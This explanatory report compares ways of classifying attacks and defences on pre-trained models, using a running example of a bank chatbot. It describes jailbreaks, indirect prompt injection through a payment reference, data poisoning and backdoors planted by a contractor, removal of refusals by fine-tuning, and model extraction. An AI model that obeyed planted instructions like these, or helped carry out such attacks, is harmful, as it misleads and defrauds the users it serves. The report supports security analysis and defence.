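# Classifying attacks and defences on pre-trained models by whether they alter the input, the weights, or neither

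## Models, inputs, weights and levels of access

A pre-trained model is a machine-learning model trained once on broad data and then reused by many people for different tasks, either as it stands or after further training. The best-known examples are the language models behind chatbots. An attack makes the model behave in a way its developer or users did not want, or extracts information they meant to keep private. A defence makes the attack fail or makes it harder. *New Emerged Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Model* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proposes sorting attacks and defences by whether they alter the model's input, the model itself, or neither. To judge that proposal, a reader needs to know what counts as an input, what the weights are, and how much access an attacker has to each.

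### What a model computes

A model is a function:

y = f_θ(x)

Here x is the input and y is the output. The symbol θ (theta) stands for the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns any input into an output. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights.

For a language model, x is text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, a guide for developers, gives a rule of thumb for English of about four characters per token. The model computes a score z, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

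p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The surrounding software picks the next token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of x and runs the function again, repeating until the answer is complete. So y can mean either the probabilities or the finished text, and a provider can share the text without the probabilities.

The input also contains more than the user typed. An application's developer usually puts standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's message, and the application may add web pages, emails or database search results. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, attributes many weaknesses of language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions.

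An image-text model works differently. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, takes an image and a caption as x. One part of the network turns the image into a list of numbers u, and another turns the caption into a list v of the same length. Such lists are called embeddings. The output is their cosine similarity,

y = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is high when the caption fits the picture, because training pushed the embeddings of matching pairs together. To classify a photograph, a user compares it with "a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat" and so on, and takes the caption with the highest score.

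### Three stages and who acts at each

Yang and colleagues divide a model's life into pre-training, fine-tuning and inference.

In pre-training, the owner collects a large dataset D, starts from random weights and adjusts them over weeks or months to reduce a loss L, a number that measures how far the model's outputs fall from the data. Roughly, training looks for

θ* = argmin_θ Σ L(f_θ(x), y),

with the sum running over the examples in D. For a language model, the y in each example is simply the token that came next in the original text. The formula makes one thing plain: the weights depend on D, so anyone who can write into D has some hold on the weights. Developers take much of D from the public internet, where strangers write it. Vassilev and colleagues give the case of a dataset that its publisher distributes as a list of web addresses. An attacker may be able to buy some of the domains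 on the list and put new content there before anyone downloads it.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller dataset chosen for a purpose. It can update all the weights or only some of them, and updating only some becomes more practical as models grow. The developer usually fine-tunes first, to turn a predictor of internet text into an assistant that declines harmful requests. One common method trains the model on example answers that people wrote. Another has people compare pairs of answers, trains a second model to predict their preferences, and adjusts the first model's weights towards answers that the second model scores highly. Customers may then fine-tune the model for their own work, which can undo the effects of the developer's fine-tuning.

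At inference, a model normally computes an output from the input x without changing its weights. Several parties can still influence the output: the company that hosts the model, the developer who writes the system prompt, the user, and any outsider whose web page or email ends up in x.

### The attacks in brief

Model extraction uses a model's outputs to copy its behaviour or recover part of its weights. A rival firm might send many sentences to a translation service and train its own model on the translations. Membership inference tests whether an item was in the training data. It also has legitimate uses. For example, a photographer could use it to check whether an image model was trained on her pictures.

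An adversarial example is an input with a small change δ that makes the output wrong, so that f_θ(x + δ) ≠ f_θ(x). A limit ‖δ‖ ≤ ε keeps the change too slight for people to notice. For example, faint noise across a photo of a dog might lead CLIP to match it with "cat". A typographic attack adds visible words to the picture instead of noise, such as a note reading "pear" stuck to an apple, which leads the model to label the apple a pear.

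A jailbreak gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse, for example by presenting a request for burglary advice as a scene in a novel. Prompt injection places instructions in a model's input to override those of its developer or user. It is indirect when the instructions are in material the model reads, as when an email assistant summarises a message containing a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) call an attack a jailbreak when the user works against the model's designer, and a prompt injection when a third party works against the user. Others use "prompt injection" more broadly, and Vassilev and colleagues also include cases where a user overrides an application's system prompt.

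Data poisoning plants items in the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. For example, a spammer might add junk mail labelled "legitimate" to a spam filter's training data. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. A backdoored model with altered weights θ′ gives the right answer on an ordinary input x and the attacker's answer on x with the trigger Δ added. For instance, a backdoored coding assistant might write sound code except in files that mention a certain company. An attacker can install a backdoor by poisoning the training data or by editing the weights directly.

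Tampering changes a model's weights or its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way from x to y) to alter its behaviour. A simple example is downloading a model and fine-tuning it until it stops refusing requests.

Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal under a stated test. An attack that gets harmful answers to 45 of 50 test requests has a success rate of 90%. The rate depends on how many tries the attacker had and who judged the answers, so it means little without details of the test.

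### A ladder of access

Which of these attacks a person can mount depends on what that person can reach.

| Access | What the attacker can see | What the attacker can change |
|---|---|---|
| Observing only | Traces of other people's use, such as timing or power draw | Nothing |
| Text answers | The text the model returns | The input |
| Answers with token probabilities | The text, plus probabilities for some candidate tokens | The input |
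| A fine-tuning service | The tuned model's answers | The input, and through training examples the weights of the customer's own version |
| Downloaded weights | Weights, activations and gradients | Everything, in the attacker's own copy |
| Control of training data | The planted items, and perhaps nothing of the model | Through the data, the weights of the developer's model |

An attacker can gain information just by observing a side channel, which is a physical or incidental trace of a computation, such as its running time, its memory use or the electromagnetic signal from the chip. Vassilev and colleagues cite work that recovered simple neural networks from electromagnetic traces.

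An ordinary customer gets text answers, and token probabilities add detail about them. OpenAI describes a setting that returns the logarithm of the probability of each output token, along with a few of the most likely alternatives at each position. Developers use these numbers to gauge how confident a model is. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a customer can also analyse them to work out details of the architecture, such as the length of the lists of numbers the model uses internally.

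Providers do not always offer token probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability parameters from any request that has the model reason before it answers. Developers cannot switch off reasoning in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so they get no token probabilities from those two models.

With a fine-tuning service, the customer uploads examples and the provider runs the training. Google Cloud describes this process as adjusting the model's weights to reduce the difference between its predictions and the customer's labels. The customer can then query the tuned model but doesn't necessarily receive its weights. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* reference page for tuning jobs lists a field for naming the folder where output files go, but the field is available only for open source models. This suggests that customers who tune Gemini, Google's own model, never receive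 the resulting weights.

OpenAI is withdrawing this kind of access. On May 7, 2026, it closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had not used it before, and from January 6, 2027, no customer will be able to start a new fine-tuning job. Models already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. A recent example is Inkling, from the company Thinking Machines. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), its full weights are on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and the company also offers it on Tinker, its fine-tuning service, so the same model can be available at two levels of access. Anyone with the weights can also compute gradients. The gradient with respect to x shows how a tiny change in each part of the input would change the output,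 which an attacker can use to decide how to alter the input. The gradient with respect to θ shows the same for each weight, and fine-tuning uses it to update the weights.

Control of training data does not fit well into these levels of access. Someone who buys an expired domain and fills it with planted text may have no account with the developer and may never see the model's answers, yet that text can change the weights of a model that millions of people use.

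### Seeing is not changing

Seeing more of a model does not always bring more control over it, so the ladder is not a single scale. A customer who fine-tunes a hosted model changes its weights without seeing them. A poisoner changes the weights by tampering with the training data, without touching the model. Someone who plants a malicious web page changes the input x and may never see the output y. A thief who copies a hosted model's weights can see everything about the model but cannot alter the version that the company serves to its customers.

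Vassilev and colleagues list an attacker's capabilities separately from the attacker's knowledge. They put public fine-tuning services and openly accessible weights under one capability, control of the model, although only open weights let the attacker see the model's internals. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) also describes "de facto white-box access", in which an outside auditor may run any process on a model, including gradient computation and fine-tuning, but cannot copy its parameters.

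The effect of changing a model's weights also depends on whose copy changes. A person who removes the refusals from a downloaded model has altered one private copy, but if the same person uploads a doctored model, everyone who downloads it gets the change. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors planted this way persisted after the people who downloaded the model had fine-tuned it for their own purposes.

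### White, grey and black boxes

Most of the literature reduces levels of access to three categories. White-box access means full knowledge of the model, including its weights and gradients. Black-box access means being able to send queries and see outputs, but not the model's internals. Grey-box access is anything in between. API-only access means access through a provider's service. A service that returns only text gives its customers black-box access, but one that also returns token probabilities or offers fine-tuning is harder to classify.

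Researchers draw the lines between levels of access in different places, partly because they are considering different users. For example, Nasr and colleagues, who study attackers, call a model that returns token probabilities a black box "with logits". Casper and colleagues and Charnock and colleagues, who write about auditors and outside evaluators, call the same access grey-box.

Sources disagree on which level of access includes fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues list it under white-box access. Charnock and colleagues call it grey-box when evaluators can supply only their own data, and white-box when they can also specify the loss function. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts custom fine-tuning in a separate category, "outside-the-box", together with source code, logs and training data.

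The largest practical difference between definitions of white-box access is whether they include the training data. Yang and colleagues and Vassilev and colleagues both define a white-box attacker as one who knows the training data as well as the model. Vassilev and colleagues, writing for NIST, explicitly class an attacker who has the parameters but not the data as grey-box. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defines white-box access as access to the weights, the training procedure and the source code, but typically not the data. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, write for people investigating incidents after they happen. They include the training data in white-box access, and use grey-box for the access of a firm that holds the prompts, logs and document stores of a system built on someone else's model.

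A person who downloads an open-weight model without its training data is thus a white-box attacker under Nasr and colleagues' definition and a grey-box attacker under NIST's. Loose use of "black-box" can be more misleading, because an attack described that way may depend on token probabilities, which a customer of GPT-6 Astra cannot get.

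## The case for sorting by what is changed

Yang and colleagues classify attacks by comparing what the target computes before and after the attack. In a no-change attack, the target still computes f_θ(x), and the attacker only collects the answers. In an input-change attack, it computes f_θ(x′), where x′ is the altered input. In a model-change attack, it computes f_θ′(x), where θ′ is the altered weights.

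Each class comes with a threat model, a set of assumptions about who the attacker is, what the attacker can see and edit, and whether the attacker aims to hijack the model or copy it. Yang and colleagues list the types of attack in each class and the strategies for carrying out each type. The same type can appear in two classes. For example, a jailbreak changes the input when it works through a prompt, and changes the model when it works through fine-tuning.

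A bank might download an open-weight language model, fine-tune it on old customer chats, and run it on its own servers as a customer chatbot. Customers could reach the model only by typing messages.

### Attacking the chatbot

In the no-change class, Yang and colleagues assume a malicious user of a closed commercial model who wants to copy it or extract private information from it. This attacker knows nothing about the weights or the training and "can not edit the model input", which presumably means sending only ordinary queries, since the attacker must query the model to learn anything from it. The class contains model extraction and membership inference, both of which happen only at inference. Every example in the survey assumes black-box access, because an attacker has no need to extract a model whose weights are already public.

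A rival of the bank could open a few accounts, ask the bank's chatbot 40,000 ordinary questions about mortgages and overdrafts, and train its own chatbot on the answers, all without changing the bank's chatbot. This makes sense only if the questions cost less than building a chatbot from scratch, which is why much of the research that Yang and colleagues cite is about reducing the number of questions.

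An input-change attacker is also a malicious user, but one who edits what the model reads in order to mislead it. The target can be open or closed. Yang and colleagues place these attacks at inference too, and call them the most popular kind of attack on pre-trained models. The class covers adversarial examples, typographic attacks, jailbreaks and prompt injection, along with some backdoors and some membership inference. The strategies differ in how the attacker finds an input that works:

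| Strategy | How the attacker finds the input | Access needed | Example in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | By hand, from experience | The target's answers | A collection of 78 jailbreak prompts that people had used on ChatGPT |
| Query-based | By trying variants on the target and keeping what works | The target's answers, sometimes with probabilities | Swapping words for near-synonyms until BERT, an early language model, misreads the sentence |
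| Gradient-based | By computing which changes move the output most | The target's weights | Adding noise to pictures that CLIP then misreads |
| Transfer-based | By working on a different model and trying the result on the target | The other model's weights | Tuning prompts on Vicuna, an open model, and using them on ChatGPT, Claude and Bard |

Writing prompts by hand takes a lot of labour, and the prompts can stop working when the developer updates the model. Using gradients makes the search more effective but requires white-box access, which the threat model for this class rules out and which Yang and colleagues consider unrealistic. Transfer avoids the need for that access, and they found experiments showing that it works but no solid theory of why.

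At the bank, a fraudster might send a customer one penny with an instruction to the chatbot in the payment reference. When the customer asks for a summary of recent payments, the chatbot reads the reference and tells the customer to ring the fraudster's number. The weights are unchanged, and the next customer gets normal service.

Model-change attacks alter the model's weights or architecture. Yang and colleagues assume that the attacker is a service provider or a malicious user with white-box access, working on a publicly available model. These attacks can happen during pre-training, fine-tuning or inference, and they follow three strategies. A poison-based attacker only plants training data and leaves the training to someone else. A training-based attacker runs the training, usually adding an extra goal to the loss. An edit-based attacker changes the model directly, for example by rewriting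 a small set of weights so that a trigger produces a chosen answer. Yang and colleagues also count changes to sampling settings as edits, though these don't alter the weights.

Suppose a contractor who prepares the bank's fine-tuning data adds a few hundred invented chats in which the adviser recommends a certain investment fund whenever a customer mentions retirement. This attack is poison-based. If the contractor also ran the fine-tuning and rewrote the loss to reinforce this recommendation, the attack would be training-based. If the contractor instead altered numbers in the stored weights file, the attack would be edit-based.

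Yang and colleagues give two reasons why attacks that alter the weights are different for pre-trained models. Training such a model from scratch costs so much that most attackers target fine-tuning instead. People who build on a pre-trained model also often leave its weights frozen, so a planted change survives, whereas with older models a user's own retraining might have weakened it.

### Defending the chatbot

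A no-change defence leaves both the weights and the input as they are, so the defender is mostly limited to detection. The defender can inspect the input, the model or the output. To catch the penny payment, the bank could run a classifier over each payment reference and drop suspicious ones before the chatbot reads them. A second program could check each answer for phone numbers that don't belong to the bank. Neither would catch the contractor's planted chats, but a scan of the model might. In one family of scans, the defender searches, for each output, for the smallest change that pushes any input towards that output. If a very small change is enough for only one output, the model may contain a backdoor.

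Yang and colleagues say that no-change defences suit many models because they don't require details of the model. That is true of filters on inputs and outputs, but backdoor scans, as they note later, need gradients and therefore the weights.

Input-change defences alter the model's input, either by disturbing a malicious input until it stops working or by adding a defence prompt. The bank's software could paraphrase every payment reference before passing it on, or wrap the customer's request in a reminder to treat payment references as information only. These changes can make answers to honest customers worse. Yang and colleagues describe some defences that avoid this problem by disturbing only inputs that already look suspicious. They also call defence prompts "too ideal", because nobody can prepare for every unknown attack.

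The survey groups all its model-change defences under adversarial training, a term it uses broadly. In the basic version, the defender collects or generates malicious inputs and fine-tunes the model to handle them correctly. The bank could fine-tune the chatbot on thousands of payment lists containing planted instructions until it ignores those instructions. It could counter the contractor's backdoor by fine-tuning on clean chats, or by averaging the suspect weights with those of a clean copy. All of these defences require white-box access and computing time, and they may reduce the quality of answers to ordinary questions.

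Yang and colleagues also split defences by timing. A before-attack defence stops an attack as it arrives or before it does harm, and an after-attack defence deals with a model that an attack has already affected. Their tables group the published methods into 23 rows. Six of the nine no-change rows are after-attack defences, including filters that catch a harmful answer once the model has produced it. Four of the six input-change rows and five of the eight model-change rows are before-attack defences, and two more model-change rows work at either time.

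Only one of the 23 rows describes a defence against a no-change attack. It is a watermark, a harmless backdoor that the owner trains into the model and that a copy inherits. The bank could use it to recognise its own chatbot in the rival's product, but the rival would already have the copy. The tables list no defence against membership inference.

### What the class tells a defender

Yang and colleagues never argue for their scheme in one place, but their comments on the classes together make a case for it. Someone who knows an attack's class knows what trace to look for, who could have carried it out, and what a defender has to control to counter it.

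Traces matter most when a defender has seen the damage but doesn't know the cause. Suppose the bank finds that its chatbot has been recommending the fund. It can run the recorded conversation many times through a copy of the weights from before the last round of fine-tuning and compare the answers. If the older copy doesn't recommend the fund, the change in weights is the likely cause, and the bank should look at the training data. If the older copy recommends it too, the bank can remove parts of the input until the recommendation stops, which should lead it to any planted text. It doesn't need to know the attacker's motive. The test only works if the older copy is clean, and if the backdoor came with the downloaded model, no earlier copy at the bank will be. The test also wouldn't detect the rival's 40,000 questions, since the model answered all of them normally.

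Changed weights are also harder to interpret than a changed input. Yang and colleagues point out that a defender who compares two sets of weights can't tell whether an attack or harmless fine-tuning caused the difference, and they think this is one reason there are few studies on the subject. *Model Manipulation*, part of a RAND security guide, likewise warns of "silent misbehavior that is difficult to detect".

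The possible attackers also differ by class. Anyone with an account could have copied the chatbot. The instruction could have been planted by anyone able to put text in front of the chatbot, and if it was in a payment reference, that includes anyone who had a customer's account number and could send a penny to it. Changing the weights requires some access to the training data, the stored model or the software around them. RAND lists compromised suppliers, insiders, stolen credentials and tampered build processes as routes, and rates such attacks moderate in difficulty and high in consequence.

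Changing the model can also do wider damage than changing an input. In *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020) observe that manipulating an input affects how the model handles that input, while manipulating the training data affects how it handles future inputs. The penny payment misleads one customer, but the contractor's chats could mislead everyone who asks about retirement until the bank replaces the model.

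The scheme is probably most useful to practitioners for showing which defences they can apply themselves. If the bank rented a closed model from a provider, it could still filter messages and answers and rewrite payment references. It could not retrain the model or scan the weights for backdoors, and would have to rely on the provider for both. Yang and colleagues write that model-change defences cannot apply to closed models, which is true for customers but not for the provider, who has full access to the weights and can retrain them.

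### Judgements that need testing

Yang and colleagues also judge each class, and these judgements are less secure than the definitions. They say that defenders cannot tell whether a no-change attack has taken place, because it doesn't disturb the model's normal working, and so must prepare in advance. But defenders can also look for signs outside the model. Forty thousand questions from three accounts would stand out in the bank's logs, unless the rival spread them over thousands of accounts. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues had already suggested a way to notice clumsy probing of an intrusion detector, a program that sorts network traffic into normal and hostile. If many events suddenly cluster near the line between the two, someone may be trying to locate that line. They called their defences speculative and expected an arms race over this one.

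Yang and colleagues say that attacks that change the input are simple to design and effective, but easy to defend against because malicious inputs differ from clean ones. They also expect attackers to get better at disguising these inputs. How easy the defence is therefore depends on how well attackers can hide the difference, which needs to be tested by experiment. They add that researchers have not widely studied input changes to older, single-task models. This is hard to reconcile with McGraw and colleagues' 2020 description of adversarial examples as probably the most commonly discussed attacks on machine learning, so much so that they drew attention away from other risks.

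The survey's own table gives reason to doubt its most consequential judgement, that model-change attacks are the most powerful and cannot reach closed models. If that were right, a company could avoid the whole class by keeping its weights private. Of the table's 17 rows of model-change attacks, 12 assume white-box access and five assume black-box access. Those five are all poison-based, like the contractor's attack on the bank, which needed no access to the weights. Fine-tuning services are another route, though only to a customer's own version of a closed model. The judgement may still hold for someone who wants to edit the weights that a provider serves to everybody.

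The evidence behind all these judgements is also fairly old. The most recent models attacked in the survey's tables are from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3, and many experiments used much smaller models such as BERT and CLIP.

### An older division

Sorting attacks by what they alter goes back at least to Barreno and colleagues, who classified attacks on learning systems along three axes. One axis, influence, separates causative attacks, which alter the training process through the training data, from exploratory attacks, which probe the finished system or analyse it offline without altering training. The other two axes separate attacks aimed at particular cases from those aimed at any case, and attacks that let hostile events through from those that cause so many errors that the system becomes useless.

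The two classes called for different defences. Against causative attacks, Barreno and colleagues proposed regularisation, which adds a penalty for complexity to the training objective:

f* = argmin_f [ Σ L(f(x), y) + λJ(f) ]

J(f) grows with the complexity of the model f, and λ sets its weight. A larger λ limits how much planted data can change the model, but it also reduces the influence of legitimate data. The paper proposes hiding information to defend against exploratory attacks. To detect causative attacks, it suggests that the owner keep a private set of known intrusions and test the detector on it after each round of training. A sudden rise in misses would suggest that someone had tampered with the training data.

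For one simple detector, they worked out how much a causative attack costs. The detector treats every event inside a ball of fixed radius as normal, centres the ball on the average of its training data and retrains on whatever it accepts. The attacker wants to drag the ball until it covers a particular intrusion, and does so by feeding in events at the edge of the ball on the side facing that intrusion. If the detector starts with N honest events and the ball has to move D times its own radius, the number M of planted events must satisfy

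M ≥ N(e^D − 1).

With 1,000 honest events at the start, moving the ball by one radius takes at least 1,719 planted events, and moving it by three takes more than 19,000. This is a worst case for the defender, because the attacker knows the detector completely and supplies all the new data. The difficulty of an exploratory attack depends instead on what the attacker already knows. Barreno and colleagues thought that someone who knew the learning algorithm might need only a few well-chosen probes, while someone who knew nothing about the boundary might have to search the whole space.

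Yang and colleagues in effect widen the causative class into a model-change class that also covers direct edits to the weights, which matter more now that people download and share trained models. They also split exploratory attacks into those that alter the input and those that only query the model. In 2006 the two went together, because an intruder looking for traffic that a detector would miss was learning about the detector and testing inputs at the same time.

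McGraw and colleagues came closer to the later scheme. They sorted attacks by whether the attacker manipulates the system or extracts information from it, and by whether the attack targets the training data, the input or the model, which gives six categories. Manipulating the data, which they equate with causative attacks, and manipulating the model both correspond roughly to model-change. Manipulating the input corresponds to input-change, and the three kinds of extraction correspond roughly to no-change.

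### Who uses the scheme

Yang and colleagues posted the survey's only version as a preprint on 12 November 2024, and it seems never to have appeared in a journal. Its pages carry the name of a computing journal and a publication date of August 2018, both probably left over from a template. No other published work seems to have adopted its labels "no-change", "input-change" and "model-change".

Similar classifications are in regular use, though. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) is RAND's guide for developers, security experts and policy professionals. RAND's *The AI Threat Landscape* (2026) bases its list of threats on the taxonomy from McGraw's institute. *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems*, from Japan's AI Safety Institute, groups attacks by whether they come through training, the model, the input or the output. *Attacking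 Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models that make predictions from tables of data, has a "manipulated object" column in its summary of attacks.

Other papers use what the attacker alters as one label among several. *SoK* (2025), a review of prompt security, labels attacks first by the attacker's access and then by the point of intervention, and allows an attack to have several labels. Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy for NIST (2025) classifies attacks by the life-cycle stage at which they happen, as well as by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) still introduces the field with a three-property taxonomy derived from the one of 2006.

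Of the three classes, the no-change class has the least support in other classifications. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) groups the extraction of private data with jailbreaks and prompt injection, as attacks that go through the model's input and need no access to its training or weights. *Input threats*, by OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, also counts data extraction and model copying as input attacks. Its definition covers any attacker who crafts inputs for a deployed system.

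## The case for sorting by goal, access or flow of information

Yang and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker alters. Other researchers sort them by the harm the attacker wants to do, by what the attacker can see of the model, or by the direction information moves between data and model. Each scheme would group the attacks on the bank's chatbot differently.

### Sorting by goal

The taxonomy that Vassilev and colleagues wrote for NIST, published in March 2025 as AI 100-2 E2025, puts goals first. For generative models, which produce text, images or other content, it has four:

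- **Availability breakdown:** the attacker stops other people from getting timely and consistent service.
- **Integrity violation:** the attacker makes the system produce output that serves the attacker instead of its intended purpose.
- **Privacy compromise:** the attacker obtains restricted information, such as training data, a user's documents or the model's weights.
- **Misuse enablement:** the attacker gets round restrictions that the owner has placed on the model's output.

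The first three come from general computer security, where the third is more often called confidentiality. Misuse is an addition for generative models, and a separate taxonomy for predictive models, such as spam filters, has only the first three.

Within each goal, Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the capability they require. Generative models have four of these:

| Capability | What the attacker can do | Attacks that use it |
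|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Insert or modify training examples | Data poisoning |
| Query access | Send inputs to the model and read the answers | Prompt injection, model extraction, theft of system prompts |
| Resource control | Modify documents or web pages that the model will read | Indirect prompt injection |
| Model control | Modify the weights, through a fine-tuning service or a downloaded copy | Planting backdoors, removing refusals |

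The argument for sorting by goal first is that a defender has particular things to protect, and one technique can threaten several of them. The fraudster used an instruction hidden in a penny payment to tell the bank's customer to ring a false number, which is an integrity violation. The same fraudster could use a payment reference to make the chatbot pass on the customer's earlier messages, or to keep it so busy that it never answers. Under Yang and colleagues' scheme, all three are input-change attacks and leave the same kind of trace, but the bank must warn customers about the number in the first case, report a data breach in the second and restore the service in the third.

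The generative part of the NIST taxonomy's index has 20 entries but only 13 distinct attacks, because four of them appear under more than one goal. Prompt injection appears under all four goals, indirect prompt injection under three, and data poisoning and backdoor poisoning under two each.

Some defences also follow the asset more closely than the method. Differential privacy, for example, is a way of training that adds noise so that no single record can affect the result much. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, M the training procedure, and S any set of possible results. Differential privacy guarantees that

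P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S),

where a smaller ε means stronger protection. Now let S be the results that would lead an attacker to conclude that the record was in the training data. The attacker's chance of being right about a real member is then at most e^ε times the chance of a false alarm. If ε is 1 and the attacker wrongly flags 1% of non-members, the attacker can detect at most 2.7% of members.

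Differential privacy limits membership inference, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that it guarantees nothing against model extraction, because it protects the training data and not the model. Yang and colleagues put both attacks in the no-change class, so a defender can't see this difference from the classification. The NIST taxonomy puts both under privacy but separates attacks on data from attacks on the model, and the guarantee covers only the first group. Even for data, the guarantee is often weak in practice. The US Census Bureau, for example, used ε = 19.61 for its 2020 release, which makes e^ε about 330 million.

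Sorting by goal has drawbacks too. A defender who finds a strange instruction in a payment reference can see that someone altered the input, but may have to guess why. Some attacks also serve only to enable others. Vassilev and colleagues write that model extraction is often a step towards stronger attacks, which the attacker can develop using the copied model. Their index also has a fifth heading, supply chain attacks, which describes a route into the system rather than a goal.

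People who sort attacks by goal don't always agree on what an attack's goal is. Vassilev and colleagues file jailbreaks under misuse. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, use the three traditional goals as a secondary classification and file jailbreaks under integrity. They also list data poisoning as an attack on integrity alone. Yet they describe poisoning that only makes a model less useful, and they call it an availability attack.

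NIST (2026) keeps the structure in a draft successor, released on 9 November with comments open until 18 December. The draft focuses on agentic systems, in which a model takes actions with software tools, and adds an index of attacks on them.

### Sorting by access

Some researchers sort attacks by access because what an attacker can see determines which algorithms the attacker can run. Nasr and colleagues, who tested defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, define three settings. The first is white-box access. In the second, the attacker can send any input and see the scores for all possible tokens or classes. In the third, the attacker sees only the final text or label.

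To see why this matters, suppose an attacker wants to alter an image x so that a model mislabels it. Let L(x) be a loss that falls as the model's output gets closer to the label the attacker wants. With the weights, the attacker can calculate in a single backward pass how L would respond to a small change in every pixel. With scores alone, the attacker can still measure L, but has to estimate each slope by trial:

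∂L/∂x_i ≈ [L(x + h·e_i) − L(x − h·e_i)] / 2h

Here e_i picks out one number in the image, and h is a small step. Each slope takes two queries. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so one full gradient would take 301,056 queries. Attackers can estimate the gradient with fewer queries, but the results are noisier.

An attacker who sees only the final label can't measure L, and learns only whether an attempt worked. Attacks on language models can partly get around this. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks in which one model writes the attempts and another rates the target's answers. The attacker uses these ratings in place of the missing scores, and needs nothing from the target except its text.

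Sorting by access has a practical advantage because a provider can know in advance what access it gives, and can control it. The bank knows what its chatbot returns, but it can't know what its next attacker will want. If a provider stops returning token probabilities, it removes the second setting for all its customers, whatever they meant to do with them.

Sorting by access also makes test results easier to compare. Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker has a lot of computing power in all three settings, so that a defence can't pass merely because the test used too little. They don't consider a defence secure if a cluster of graphics processors could overcome it in 24 hours. With computing power fixed, a difference in results between settings is evidence about the effect of access.

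The same levels of access appear in very different attacks. In model inversion, an attacker uses a model's outputs to reconstruct data resembling its training data. Wang and Luan distinguish between attackers with access to full gradients, probabilities or only labels, and note that the number of queries becomes critical when only labels are available. They make similar distinctions for membership inference and poisoning. This suggests that access works well as a second level of sorting, beneath some other division.

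Sorting by access works less well as the first level because the three settings all describe someone querying a finished model. They leave out the contractor who plants invented chats in the bank's training data, and a customer who uploads examples to a fine-tuning service.

Attackers can also use access to one model to attack another, as in transfer-based attacks. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that it is feasible to attack closed systems using open-weight models, so a classification based on access to the target can understate the attacker's resources.

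Nasr and colleagues also question how much the extra access helps against language models. Text consists of separate tokens, so an attacker can't shift a word slightly along a gradient as they could a pixel. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on the text.

### An earlier scheme, by stage and actor

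Guo, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Threats to Pre-trained Language Models*, tied access to the stage at which a person handles the model. A publisher pre-trains it, a service provider fine-tunes it for a task, and a user sends it queries. They then sorted attacks by goal into backdoors, evasion (their term for inputs that mislead the model), data theft and model theft.

In the table of published work, an attack's stage and goal closely match. Every backdoor attack comes from a malicious publisher during pre-training, and every evasion attack comes from a user querying the finished service. Someone who knew the stage at which an attacker acts could therefore make a good guess at the type of attack.

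Guo and colleagues also identified two ways pre-training helps attackers. "Landscape" transferability means that an attack on one fine-tuned model may work on another, especially when both come from the same pre-trained model. "Portrait" transferability means that a backdoor in the pre-trained model can pass into models built from it. If the bank had built its chatbot on a popular open model, a fraudster could practise on their own copy of that model, and a dishonest publisher could have planted a backdoor in it before the bank downloaded it.

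Stage and goal no longer match neatly. The 2022 table does not include jailbreaks, prompt injection or customers who fine-tune a model to remove its refusals. In a footnote, Guo and colleagues set aside backdoors planted by the person doing the fine-tuning, because the process was the same as attacking a stand-alone model. In their scheme, the service provider is either the publisher's victim or an attacker trying to extract private information. With a public fine-tuning service, the customer who fine-tunes the model can be the attacker, and the company that trained it can be the victim.

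### Sorting by direction

Wang and Luan, whose survey appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in March 2026, start from two assets, data and models. An attack can go from either to either:

- **Data to data:** the attacker transforms protected data, for example by removing a watermark from an image or decrypting a file without the key.
- **Data to model:** the attacker uses data to make a model misbehave, through poisoning, harmful fine-tuning or jailbreaks.
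- **Model to data:** the attacker uses a model to learn about its training data, through membership inference, model inversion or getting the model to repeat what it memorised.
- **Model to model:** the attacker uses one model's answers to build a copy.

The main argument for sorting by goal, access or flow of information is that one attack can make another easier, so researchers shouldn't study attacks one at a time. Planted training data can make a model overfit, or fit its training examples too closely. This widens the gap between its answers about those examples and its answers about new ones, which membership inference relies on. A successful extraction gives the attacker a private copy of the model on which to attempt model inversion or develop adversarial examples. Harmful fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals, which makes later jailbreaks easier.

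A thief could use model inversion to produce data resembling a company's training set, train a new model on it, and claim to have gathered the data independently. Ownership checks might then fail to trace the new model to the company.

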